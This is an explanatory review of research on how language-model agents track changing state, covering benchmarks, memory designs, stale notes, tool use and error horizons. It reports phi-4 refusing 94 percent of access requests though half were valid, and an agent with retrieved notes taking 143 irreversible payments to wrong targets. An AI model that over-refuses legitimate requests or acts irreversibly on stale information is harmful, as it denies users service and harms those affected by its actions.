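*ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds that must run through a series of stages. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with a few. The test also involves physics and geometry, so the drop can't be attributed to tracking alone. The drop was much smaller when the same model worked inside OpenAI's Codex agent, which shows that the surrounding software can matter as much as the model.

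### A sudden collapse as the state grows

In Song and Cai's experiments, agents usually lost track of the state about two steps before their first invalid action. To find out whether this happens gradually, Song and Cai varied the number of facts the agent had to track and the number of conditions an action depended on. Each agent had a limit of 40 steps. At every step, one model call chose an action from a written estimate of the state, another updated the estimate, and a third checked the action but could not change it.

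The clearest result came from a puzzle in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. The main model, claude-haiku-4-5, succeeded in every run at state size 5 and in none at size 20 or above. A finer search located the drop at about 14. Song and Cai argue that success would decline smoothly if errors only accumulated, and they compare the drop to water that warms steadily and then boils.

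But accumulating errors can also produce a steep drop. Over 40 steps, an error rate of 0.1 percent per step gives a 96 percent chance of success, while an error rate of 5 percent gives 13 percent. If a larger state makes each update somewhat harder, success can go from near certain to unlikely without any threshold. The agents' estimates also got worse gradually, over several steps. Across the three environments, they matched the true state 79 to 88 percent of the time three steps before the first invalid action, and 37 to 46 percent when it occurred.

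The choice of environment also favoured a steep drop. Song and Cai used a pilot study to choose the environment for their main experiments. They required success to fall by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of difficulty, and only the puzzle met all of their criteria. This selection did not guarantee the sharpest drop in the main results, which came from varying the size of the state, because the pilot varied the number of conditions instead. Still, the other two environments showed more varied patterns, and the puzzle results don't show how common sudden collapse is.

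The drop also did not come consistently later for stronger models. In the puzzle, it came at about size 19 for gpt-4o-mini but at about size 16 for the larger GPT-4o. Agents using newer models could probably track far more than 14 facts.

It is less surprising that the state estimate fails first given that the agents based each action on their written estimate, so a wrong estimate would tend to cause a wrong action soon afterwards. An agent that can reread the full history or inspect the environment might notice the problem before acting. The theorem doesn't apply here, because these agents wrote down the state after every action.

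### What happens when agents get the true state

If state tracking is the bottleneck, agents should do much better when they are given the current state. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three simple games. At each turn, it could give the agent the exact current state, a hint for the next step of an optimal plan, or both. When it supplied the state, it could also delete the history, which the agent no longer needed. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which wrote brief reasoning before each action but did not use their longer thinking mode.

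| Game | What the agent has to track | What help did |
|---|---|---|
| ListWorld: remove items from a list by position, left to right | How earlier removals have shifted the positions | Deleting the history helped most |
| TreeWorld: search a branching tree for a value | Which branches it has not yet explored | The true state helped most |
| GridWorld: reach a goal on a grid while avoiding holes | Where it is now | A plan helped, the true state made little difference, and deleting the history did harm |

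To compare models fairly, Rakhsha and colleagues gave the larger ones longer tasks, so that all sizes started from similar success rates. The larger models gained more from being given the true state than the smaller ones. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion, even though the state they received contained everything needed to choose the best move. The larger models may have been using the record of their earlier reasoning for something other than tracking the state.

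A TC0 circuit can do the tracking in all three games in one pass, so none of them contains the hard kind. An agent's position on a grid is the sum of its moves. In ListWorld, an item's current position is its original position minus the number of items removed from in front of it. In TreeWorld, the unexplored branches are those that have appeared in the history but that the agent has not opened. The true state helped most in TreeWorld, where tracking is easy in theory but takes a lot of bookkeeping because the agent often has to return to a branch it saw many turns earlier.

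The gain from giving an agent the true state may also overstate how much of its failure came from tracking errors. With a short, accurate summary at the end of the prompt, the agent doesn't have to work out the state, but it also doesn't have to search a long history, and the summary draws its attention to the relevant facts. In GridWorld, knowing its position helped the agent little because it still had to choose a route around the holes.

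In some settings of these games, agents chose one of the best available moves more than 60 percent of the time and still completed almost none of the tasks. In ListWorld, a single wrong removal makes success impossible, so an agent with 60 percent accuracy would complete only about one in 165 tasks that needed ten removals. In GridWorld, an agent can often walk back after a wrong turn, so the same accuracy per step gets it much further.

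## Recovering the current state from long histories and stored memory

In the LUMINA experiments, a program could hand the agent the exact state at every turn. Most agents have to work out the state from some record of what has happened so far, which can take four forms:

| Memory | What goes in | What it keeps | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log in the prompt | Every event, in order | Everything that fits in the context window | Nothing, but the model must find the relevant lines again for every answer |
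| Retrieved passages | Every event, in an archive outside the prompt | The whole archive, though the model sees only a few passages | Any line that the search misses |
| Ledger or summary | New events and the model's previous notes | Whatever the model writes at each update | Anything the model leaves out or copies wrongly |
| Structured record | One typed update per event, such as "grant, service A, database B" | The current value of each fact, according to fixed rules | Earlier values and anything the format has no field for |

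Guo and Guo compared all four on their access logs.

### Pairs of logs with opposite answers

In these logs, officials grant, withdraw and reconfirm services' permission to write to databases and other resources. Some grants expire. A service can also get access through a group, and some resources accept changes only while a change window is open. The security office outranks the access administrators, who outrank the operations console, and no official can overturn a higher-ranking official's decision while it is in force. Many lines are routine messages that change nothing. At the end, the model has to determine whether a particular service may write to a particular resource. A program computes the correct answer by replaying the events under the same rules.

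The logs come in pairs. In one log, an official grants permission, withdraws it and then reconfirms it, so the answer is yes. The other log is identical except that the last two events are swapped, so the answer is no. Other pairs differ in a single field, such as the date when a grant expires. A model that reacts to alarming words or counts grants will get one log in each pair right and the other wrong, so it will score 50 percent, the same as guessing.

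Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, were right 72 to 86 percent of the time after 8 or 16 events, but 48 to 55 percent of the time after 256 events. Restored permissions were especially hard for them. With 64 events, a 14-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 11 of 19 requests for which an official had reinstated the permission.

Models also refused more often as the logs grew. At 256 events, phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, refused 94 percent of requests, although half were valid. But this bias was not the main problem. A 7-billion-parameter model still answered only 54 percent of requests correctly when Guo and Guo used the results to choose the best possible threshold for saying yes.

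### More lines, not more changes

The proven limit on a single forward pass does not predict this failure. If no grants expire, a permission depends only on the latest event from the highest-ranking source, and only one of the seven types of log pair involves expiry. Group membership and change windows also depend on the latest relevant event. A transformer can look up the latest value of a variable that has been overwritten, however long the history is.

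An experiment with two of the models supports this. Guo and Guo varied the number of changes to the permission in question, the number of events about other services, and the total length of the log. They measured how often a model leaned more towards approval in a valid case than in an invalid one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Raising the number of changes to the permission from 3 to 17 changed this figure by at most 1.5 percentage points. Including five times as many events about other services lowered it by 7 points for one model and 13 for the other, and making the log four times as long lowered it by 12 and 9 points respectively. The extra changes to the permission should have lowered the figure most if long chains of updates were the problem.

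How far back the decisive line was also made no measurable difference. The models seem to have failed to pick out the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, an effect known as dilution. When the 14-billion-parameter model received a list of the current permissions instead of a 256-event log, it was right 85 percent of the time. When it received both the list and the log, it was right only 67 percent of the time, although the list alone contained everything it needed.

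Stronger models can read longer logs before this happens. The structured record in the table comes from a smaller model that parsed each line and a fixed rule that applied the results:

| Model | Events | Correct from the full log (%) | Correct from the structured record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 256 | 70 | 96 |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 85 | 98 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,024 | 52 | not tested |
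| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 55 | 92 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 95 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 87 | 99 |

All of these except Qwen2.5-72B are reasoning models. QwQ-32B could write up to 16,384 tokens, and 25 of its 200 attempts at the longest logs ended without a decision, so reaching that limit explains only part of its fall to 52 percent.

The gap for gpt-oss-120b is less certain than it looks in the table, since a second run on the same long logs gave 90 percent instead of 87. But accuracy on long logs fell again, and by more, in a separate test about export shipments, whose rules an AI agent had written without seeing the first benchmark. At 256 events, the model got 98 percent correct from both the log and the structured record. At 1,024 events, it got 72 percent from the log and 100 percent from the record. The leading models of late 2026 would probably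 handle longer logs than gpt-oss-120b, but nobody ran them on this test. They would still need more tokens to answer from a long log than from a record. At 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b used about 28,000 tokens for an answer from the log and 1,300 for one from the record.

### Why retrieval that ignores order must fail

Many retrieval systems score passages by how well their wording matches the question and give the model the highest-scoring ones. Guo and Guo prove that this method can't work when the answer depends only on the order of events.

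Suppose a permission has changed m times, always on the word of officials of equal rank: first a grant, then withdrawals and reconfirmations in turn. One log ends with a reconfirmation, and in its twin the last two events have swapped places. The retriever may pick b lines. If it ignores order, it is no more likely to pick the final withdrawal than any of the (m − 1)/2 withdrawals, and the same goes for the reconfirmations. So the chance that it picks at least one of the two decisive lines is at most b divided by (m − 1)/2, which is 2b/(m − 1). If it picks neither, the model sees exactly the same text for both logs, and whatever it answers is wrong for one of them. Its average error is therefore at least

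½ × (1 − 2b/(m − 1)) = ½ − b/(m − 1)

With two retrieved lines and 9 changes, the error is at least 25 percent. With 65 changes, it is at least 47 percent, and three retrieval methods of this kind had errors of 48 to 50 percent in practice. Sorting the retrieved lines by date or using a deeper network doesn't help, because the decisive lines are usually missing and, as in the Hangman proof, the model can't recover information it never receives.

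A retriever that picks the latest lines about the permission solves this problem but can miss the decision that counts. If the security office makes a decision and the operations console then issues several contrary ones, only the security office's decision counts, but the console's later lines can fill all the places available to the retriever. In tests, the error was exactly 50 percent whenever they did.

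In the main benchmark, a permission changes at most four times, so the bound explains few of the failures there. An ordinary keyword search that listed its results in time order still scored only 59 to 68 percent at 256 events. Mem0, an open-source memory library that searches by similarity in meaning, scored 46 and 55 percent with two models. It found lines about the right resource but did not rank recent ones higher.

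Retrieval worked much better when Guo and Guo built the access rules into the search. Their retriever selected every line about the service's permission, its groups, and the resource's group grants and change window, which came to about three lines per question. With 256 events, the two models then scored 78 and 89 percent, about as well as with the structured record. But this approach requires the whole archive, a question known before the search, and a designer who knows which facts the answer depends on.

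### A ledger that loses its own entries

An agent could also keep notes on the current state and revise them as events arrive. Guo and Guo asked Qwen2.5-14B to keep such notes within 256 tokens, rewriting them after every 16 events. Answers based on the notes were right 66 percent of the time after 32 events, but no better than guessing after 256 events.

The same model read 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly when given them one at a time, so it could interpret the events. Its final notes averaged 171 tokens, which left room to spare, but they mentioned the permission in question in only 8 of 80 cases. In a simpler version, the whole state would have fitted into about 83 tokens and the model wrote 80 tokens, yet the relevant permission appeared in only 11 of 80 final ledgers.

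The model had deleted entries it considered inactive. Its instruction to drop superseded facts may have encouraged this, but a withdrawal that looks inactive can still matter because it blocks later grants from lower-ranking officials. A memory used only to answer questions about current permissions needs one bit per permission, for yes or no. Guo and Guo prove that a memory that must also process future events correctly has to store the rank behind each decision, which brings the total to about 2.6 bits per permission with three ranks, even if no one ever asks for the rank.

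Deletions accumulate with repeated rewriting. A log of 256 events requires 16 rewrites, and if each one preserved an entry with 90 percent probability, only about 19 percent of the earliest entries would survive.

To find out how much damage each part of the job does, Guo and Guo gave more or less of it to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 256 events:

| How the answer comes about | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
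|---|---|---|
| A model parses each line, and a rule updates the record and answers | 98 | 98 |
| The same record, but the model reads it and answers | 80 | 84 |
| The model updates a table from the parsed lines, then answers from it | 59 | 58 |
| The model keeps its own ledger from the raw lines, then answers from it | 50 | 60 |
| The model reads the full log and reasons in up to 4,096 tokens | 64 | 73 |

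A third model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 89 percent accuracy when it answered from the rule-updated record. Accuracy fell most when a model had to apply the updates itself, even though it received them already parsed. When a program kept the table and let the model change entries but not delete them, Qwen2.5-14B rose to about 70 percent, while phi-4 stayed at 53 to 61 percent. So deletion explains a good part of the loss for Qwen2.5-14B, and wrong entries explain much of the rest. The theorem explains neither, because these models write down the state and read it back, and each update only overwrites a value.

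Memory libraries that let a model decide when a new fact replaces an old one have similar trouble. *MoM* (2026) found that Mem0 recorded the change only 8.6 percent of the time when a fact was replaced, though the test used long streams of facts rather than the conversations Mem0 was designed for. In *StaleBench* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model running Mem0's update step labelled a memory as updated without rewriting its text, so the old value remained. Accuracy rose from 67 to 93 percent after the software identified each question's subject and merged the memories about it. A larger model did rewrite the text, and merging did not improve its accuracy.

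Rewriting can also spoil memories of how to do things. According to *Useful memories become faulty*, an agent that distilled lessons from its experience in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, improved for about the first 20 updates. Its score then declined and eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory.

### What a fixed rule gets wrong

A structured record depends on its parser, but later decisions correct many parsing errors. If the parser misreads a withdrawal, the next valid decision about the same permission overwrites the mistake. Guo and Guo simulated a parser that missed 10 percent of lines and reversed the meaning of another 5 percent. The final answer was wrong 13.6 percent of the time, whether the permission had changed 3 times or 33 times. The horizon formula would give a much higher error rate because it allows for no repairs.

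Errors about rank do last. If the parser mistakes an operations clerk for the security office, the clerk's decision wrongly takes effect, and nobody ranked below the security office can undo it. When the simulated parser also got 6 percent of ranks wrong, the error rate was 24 percent if two lower-ranking decisions followed the one that counted, and 70 percent if 32 did.

The rule itself can also be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a rule from a description of the policy and the format of the parsed lines. The rule gave the wrong answer for 257 of 2,000 new logs, all because the format did not specify that a reconfirmation restores a withdrawn grant. After that was corrected, the rule was right every time.

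Facts don't always fit the available categories. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory system that stored a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user later caught a cold, the rule for replacing facts worked as intended and overwrote the allergy with the cold.

The record also has to be large enough. On the access logs, a record with 32 entries worked as well as one with no limit, but with 8 or 16 entries accuracy dropped to between 55 and 61 percent. For example, if the record fills up and drops a withdrawal by the security office, a later grant from a low-ranking official takes effect by mistake.

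Building the record takes one model call per event. For 256 events, that is about 117,000 tokens, or 12,000 if the system can reuse its work on the repeated instructions. Answering each question then requires reading about 740 tokens from the record, instead of about 7,000 from the whole log. The record therefore saves tokens only after about 19 questions, or about two with reuse.

### When a summary is better than the history

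Summaries often help when the current state is compact and easy to describe. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) gave open models either the full history of a game or a running summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model updated after every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, a player needs only the disks' current positions to choose the next move. Summaries helped nearly every model on this puzzle. Qwen3-VL-32B's score, for example, rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means that all three disks reached the goal.

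In Messenger, a game in which the player must collect a message, deliver it and avoid an enemy, DeepSeek-R1-14B's score rose from 0.53 with the full history to a perfect score with summaries, but several other models did worse with summaries. Some summaries mentioned which characters were nearby but left out how far away they were.

To measure how much information the models' own summaries lost, Wong and colleagues also gave the models the exact position in the Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the exact position. A much smaller model scored 0.20, 0.16 and 0 in the same conditions, so an accurate state helps little if the model can't work out what to do with it.

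The format also matters. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.67 on the puzzle when the position was given in plain English, 0.27 when it was given as a data structure similar to JSON and 0.22 as a grid of numbers. Some models misread the −1 that marked an empty space in the grid as a disk. Plain English was the most reliable format across models, although a few did slightly better with structured data. In Guo and Guo's tests with access records, a compact code halved the number of tokens per fact, but the models read it less accurately than ordinary sentences. A program can therefore keep the record in any format, as long as it translates the relevant part into plain language for the model.

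### Keeping the old value as well as the new

An agent that rewrites its memory can lose evidence it still needs. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that received an error message after trying an invalid action. When agents rewrote their memory at every step, 26 percent of the memories still contained the message after two steps, and fewer than 1 percent did after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents with an append-only memory, where they could add notes but not change old ones.

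Append-only memory has the opposite weakness, since outdated facts stay next to current ones and the model has to tell them apart. *Ground Truth First* avoids both problems by keeping the old record, marking it as replaced and linking it to the new one. Two memory systems built this way scored 120 and 121 out of 123 on questions about updated facts, and most of their few mistakes concerned past values. But showing the model replaced records at the wrong moment can make it answer with outdated values, so the software still has to control which records it displays.

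### Requirements that arrive over several turns

A conversation is a log too, and users often add details or change their minds as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) used simulated users to compare 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code. The models received either complete instructions at the start or incomplete ones that the user filled in over several turns. They performed 39 percent worse on average when the instructions were incomplete at the start. Most of the loss was in reliability, with the same model doing well in one conversation and badly in another. Models that went wrong early tended not to recover.

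The updates here are easy, even though this looks like a failure to track state. Each turn mostly adds a requirement, and a transformer can read all the requirements in parallel once the last one has arrived. The models may struggle because they answer before they have enough information and then build on their early guesses, much as the models in the running-sum experiments made more errors after seeing their own mistakes.

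Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to models misunderstanding what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide good evidence that the models have the ability. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to instructions spread over a conversation as they would to the same instructions given all at once, which restored 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance. The training changed the models' weights but added no layers, so network depth can't have been the obstacle. Chen and colleagues write that even frontier models show the gap, but nobody seems to have repeated the full 2025 experiment on the leading models of late 2026, so the 39 percent figure may well be out of date.

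Facts about the user can also change between conversations. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about long chat histories, which ruled out retrieval failures. The model got 36 wrong. AI judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of these cases it had lost track of the current state, although human annotators tended to use this label less often. The judges did not agree on why the model had given the wrong value.

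Some changes are only implied. If a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, an assistant should stop suggesting bike routes. *STALE* (2026) tested 400 such conflicts and found that a model could recognise that a memory was out of date and still fail to act on the new information. Models were especially likely to err when the question assumed the old fact.

### Changes that nothing reports

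Even a complete and accurate record of past events can mislead an agent about the present. Suppose an agent looks up the phone number of a user's friend, sends a payment to that number and saves the details. If the number later passes to someone else and the user asks to pay the friend again, the agent finds its old note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested this with 700 tasks in simulated apps for payments, music, messages and the like. An agent attempted each task six times. After the third attempt, the researchers silently changed the data that determined the right answer or the right target. In a control group the data stayed the same. The table shows the success rate over the last three attempts:

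| Memory | Data unchanged (%) | Data changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 69 |
| Retrieved notes | 83 | 18 |
| Notes that the agent checks before use | 81 | 71 |

Memory helped until something changed, and after that the agent did far worse with memory than without it. The agent with retrieved notes also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, while the agent without memory took one. On 100 of the tasks, the success rate after the change was 21 percent with notes the agent could never overwrite, 28 percent with notes it could replace, and 66 percent without memory.

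The agent's input contains no sign of the change, so a network of any depth would make the same mistake if it trusted the note. The theorem therefore does not explain the mistake. Better retrieval can make the problem worse, because the agent finds the outdated note more reliably.

Deleting notes after a fixed time helps only partly. In a longer test with changes at irregular intervals, agents that discarded notes after two to four attempts succeeded 66 to 70 percent of the time after a change. An agent that checked its notes succeeded 89 percent of the time and cost less to run, because it didn't solve unchanged tasks again.

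To make such checks possible, Ren and Zhang store each answer with the facts it depends on, and a program looks those facts up again before the agent reuses the answer. The check can miss a change if it covers too few facts. For example, a partial check of which song in a library is the most played looks up only the previous top three. In 18 tests, an item from further down moved to first place, and the partial check missed the change every time. Checking the whole list caught all 18 changes but took about three times as many lookups.

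## Handing the state to tools, code and the environment

An agent that looks up a phone number again before each payment doesn't have to track whether the number has changed, because the contacts app holds the current value. Tools can take over tracking in three ways:

| What the tool does | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the updates | A Python interpreter runs a script | Write the right program and read its output |
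| Stores the state | A file, database or version control system holds the current values | Save the right facts and find them again |
| Reveals the state again | The agent rereads a file or runs the tests | Decide what to check, and when |

If an interpreter runs the program with five variables and prints `e`, the agent's tracking load d for `e` drops to zero, however long the program is. The rule-based record in the access-log experiments also computed updates, although a model had to parse each event first. Version control, which keeps every saved version of a codebase, stores the state and shows what changed between two versions. Tests check only the behaviour someone thought to test, so they missed the module that Valente's agent broke.

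### A fixed model with a memory outside it

In principle, a language model that can read and write an external memory can carry out any computation. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated this with Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The memory was a dictionary that stored values under names. In each cycle, a short program fetched a prompt from the dictionary, filled in stored values, sent it to the model and saved any assignments in the reply. One of these assignments determined the next prompt. The program did little more than match patterns and add or subtract one, so that it could not itself be the source of the extra computational power.

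The prompts made the model imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program encoded on its tape. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, and each step depends only on the current state and the symbol under the head. That gives 29 cases rather than 30, because one state does the same thing for both symbols. Schuurmans tested all 29 and got the right reply every time. With random sampling switched off, the same prompt should always produce the same reply, so a computation of any length built from these steps will also be correct.

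The theorems about written reasoning show that suitable weights exist, whereas this result applies to a model that Google had already trained. But the result requires unlimited memory, and Schuurmans had to write the prompts by hand. Some other models failed, and even this one could not reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent could set up such a system for itself.

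*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a model can do the same without external memory if its chain-of-thought can grow without limit. External memory therefore doesn't expand what a model can compute in principle, but in practice it lets each call be short and contain only the values the next step needs.

### Twenty to thirty swaps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how much tools help on exact multi-step problems. In its main test, a model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to turn it into a target list by swapping adjacent items, writing down each swap and the resulting list. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. Longer solutions also count if they reach the target exactly.

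Twelve models attempted the problems, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and several open models. With written reasoning alone, their accuracy fell below 50 percent at a depth of between 19 and 31. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, they solved 17 to 42 percent by writing and 76 to 94 percent when they could call a solver that finds the shortest solution. GPT-4o's results show how the gap widens:

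| Fewest swaps needed | Written reasoning (%) | Told the number of swaps (%) | With the solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 88 | 92 | 94 |
| 11–20 | 65 | 70 | 94 |
| 21–30 | 43 | 51 | 92 |
| 31–40 | 26 | 30 | 89 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 16 | 87 |
| More than 50 | 7 | 8 | 82 |

The solver did better at every depth, so the 50 percent point doesn't mark where a tool starts to help. GPT-4o also used fewer tokens with the solver, about 310 per problem compared with 1,850 without it. Encouraging models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about one point.

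Guo and colleagues explain the decline with a step error rate that rises as the reasoning gets longer:

ε(i) = ε₀ + γ·i/L

Here i is the position of the step, ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/L is how much the rate rises per step. For a whole solution to be correct, every step must be. Multiplying the chances of success at each step and using the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x) gives

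P(m correct steps) ≤ exp(−ε₀m − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, to 5 percent at step 30. The formula then gives a 50 percent horizon of about 22 steps, compared with about 35 if the error rate had stayed at 2 percent. The 95 percent horizon is between two and three steps.

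The formula gives an accuracy of about 35 percent at depth 30, close to the observed 34 percent, but this is weak support because the researchers fitted the formula to the same accuracy curve. A rising error rate fits the data clearly better than a constant one. However, deeper problems also tended to have longer lists, so part of the rise may come from the size of the state. Errors were nearly three times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one (8.9 against 3.1 percent). This would fit self-conditioning, but it could also mean that some problems were harder than others.

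### How firm the ceiling is

Guo and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an architectural ceiling. In their conference slides, they go further and state that attention "can no longer track state" beyond about 20 exact steps. The mathematics doesn't establish this. The paper's bound limits how many states a single layer's attention can distinguish, and it depends on assumptions about how independent the layer's parts are. With rough guesses for GPT-4o's design, the bound is about 18,400 bits, while an ordering of 16 items takes only 44 bits. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that total capacity doesn't limit the models.

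They suggest instead that attention spreads over more and more of the text, which makes the current state harder to read. In open models, attention did become more spread out and accuracy fell as the reasoning went on. But both change with the number of steps, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. By the paper's estimate, the measured spread explains only about 11 percent of the rise in the error rate. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to the important tokens, which the researchers did not measure separately.

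The paper's main evidence that training can't remove the limit is a fine-tuning experiment. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length, its accuracy on problems deeper than 20 swaps rose by 0.9 points, less than the 3 points set beforehand as the most the theory would allow. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points at depths up to 10 but by only 0.2 beyond 40. But this was one small model with a modest amount of training data, and the paper acknowledges that larger models and datasets would be needed to distinguish limited capacity from too little data.

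Elsewhere, transformers have tracked state for much longer without tools. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with about 80 percent accuracy, and Code World Model tracked 128 reorderings of five variables with 90 percent accuracy when it received the correct lines. Zhao's chain of calculations is perhaps the best comparison, because its model was similar in size to the smallest ones here. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, got 24 dependent steps right in 87 percent of runs, while the open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in Guo and colleagues' test fell to 50 percent at 19 or 20 swaps.

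In the list puzzle, a model has to choose the swaps as well as track their effects, while in Zhao's test and the running sum it only has to carry out given updates. The solver does both, so the gap between 17–42 and 76–94 percent overstates how much a tool that only tracked the list would help. But choosing the swaps can't be the only difficulty. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o follow a simple machine with up to 16 states through a given sequence of inputs, and its accuracy fell to 50 percent at 21 steps.

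Token limits probably explain few of the failures. Models could write up to 8,192 visible tokens, and only 12 of 2,880 sampled failures hit that limit or timed out. But that count is hard to interpret because the sample supposedly includes all 12 models on all eight tasks, and the results show only some of these combinations. The reasoning models ran at medium or default effort, so higher settings might have extended their horizons. A single horizon can also mislead. GPT-4o has a shorter horizon than Llama 3.3 70B (22 versus 28), yet it scored higher on problems deeper than 20 swaps.

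The evidence suggests that these models had horizons of about 20 to 30 steps on these tasks, not that transformers in general can't go further. The theorem about single passes doesn't explain the decline, because the models wrote down the list after every swap. According to the slides, tool-free reasoning that matched the solver's accuracy beyond the horizon would change the conclusion. GPT-5's running sum comes close to this, though on an easier task. Nobody seems to have tried the leading models of late 2026 on the list puzzles.

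The paper also reports similar horizons of 19 to 30 steps on tasks based on software bugs, websites and database queries. These results are harder to assess because the tool in the paper's prompts is a shortest-path solver, and it is unclear how one would find a bug in a codebase.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but almost never with many more disks.

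The new system, MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program copies both into the next prompt. The program stores the state, but the model still computes every update. The model never has to combine two moves, and its context stays short however long the puzzle runs.

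Every call went to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without hidden reasoning, which made an error in roughly one of 1,000 short replies. At that rate, the horizon formula allows only about 693 steps at 50 percent success. To get further, MAKER asks for several answers to every step and accepts one only when it is k votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance that a single vote is right and all the wrong votes agree on the same answer (the worst case), the chance of completing s steps is

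P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the odds against accepting a wrong answer are about a billion to one at each step, which gives a 99.9 percent chance of completing all the moves. For at least a 95 percent chance, a lead of four votes is enough with p = 0.99, and a lead of eight is needed with p = 0.9. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long takes only slightly more than ten times as much computation.

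The formula assumes that errors in different votes are independent. To make this more likely, MAKER discards replies that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rose to about 10 percent in replies longer than about 700 tokens. The model still made repeated errors at a few steps. At step 10,241, it often read a list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The right answer won after 18 votes. If the model had made that mistake more than half the time, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

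Guo and colleagues' error model is compatible with this success. In their formula, the error rate rises as a single piece of reasoning gets longer, so starting a new call for every move keeps the rate near its initial value. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks.

This method needs several things that ordinary tasks may lack. Someone had already divided the task into steps and supplied a rule for each one, which was to move the smallest disk every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The current position and the previous move contain everything the next step needs. The program can check that each disk appears exactly once, and can count votes because correct answers match exactly. When an agent fixes a bug, however, two good solutions may have no lines in common, and the number of steps isn't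 known in advance.

Meyerson and colleagues also had models divide the task themselves. Their system correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers every time and two six-digit numbers about 95 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but multiplication divides naturally into parts and has a single right answer.

### Knowing when to look again

A tool that can show the current state helps only if the agent uses it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that reads in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a customer asks about an order of 60, the agent answers from its earlier reading and wrongly says shipping is not free.

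Their test had 40 questions about facts in a set of files. The software put a false statement in a file, waited until the agent had read it, and immediately restored the true one. The agent could reread the file at any time before answering. The table shows how many of the 40 answers were correct:

| What the software did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
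| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Told the agent which file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Updated the old text in the agent's context or made it reread the file | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An alert wasn't enough, since the agents still gave 9 to 17 wrong answers after the software had identified the changed file. Automatic updating worked best and used 41 to 53 percent fewer tokens than making the agent view the changes. But the setting was favourable, because every change went through an editing tool that the software monitored. Catching a change made by another program would require watching the whole file system. Some of the correct answers given without any alert may have come from the models' own knowledge, as the questions were about public facts.

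Coding agents also rely on instruction files that developers write, and these go out of date as the code changes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three kinds of outdated line and found that agents followed two of them. For example, they ran an old test command because every task ended with running the tests. Agents followed an outdated line in 133 runs. They mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two of those runs and never opened it to check. The harness had already loaded its text into their context. The third kind gave an old location for the faulty code and did no harm, because the bug report or a quick look at the folder led the agents to the right file.

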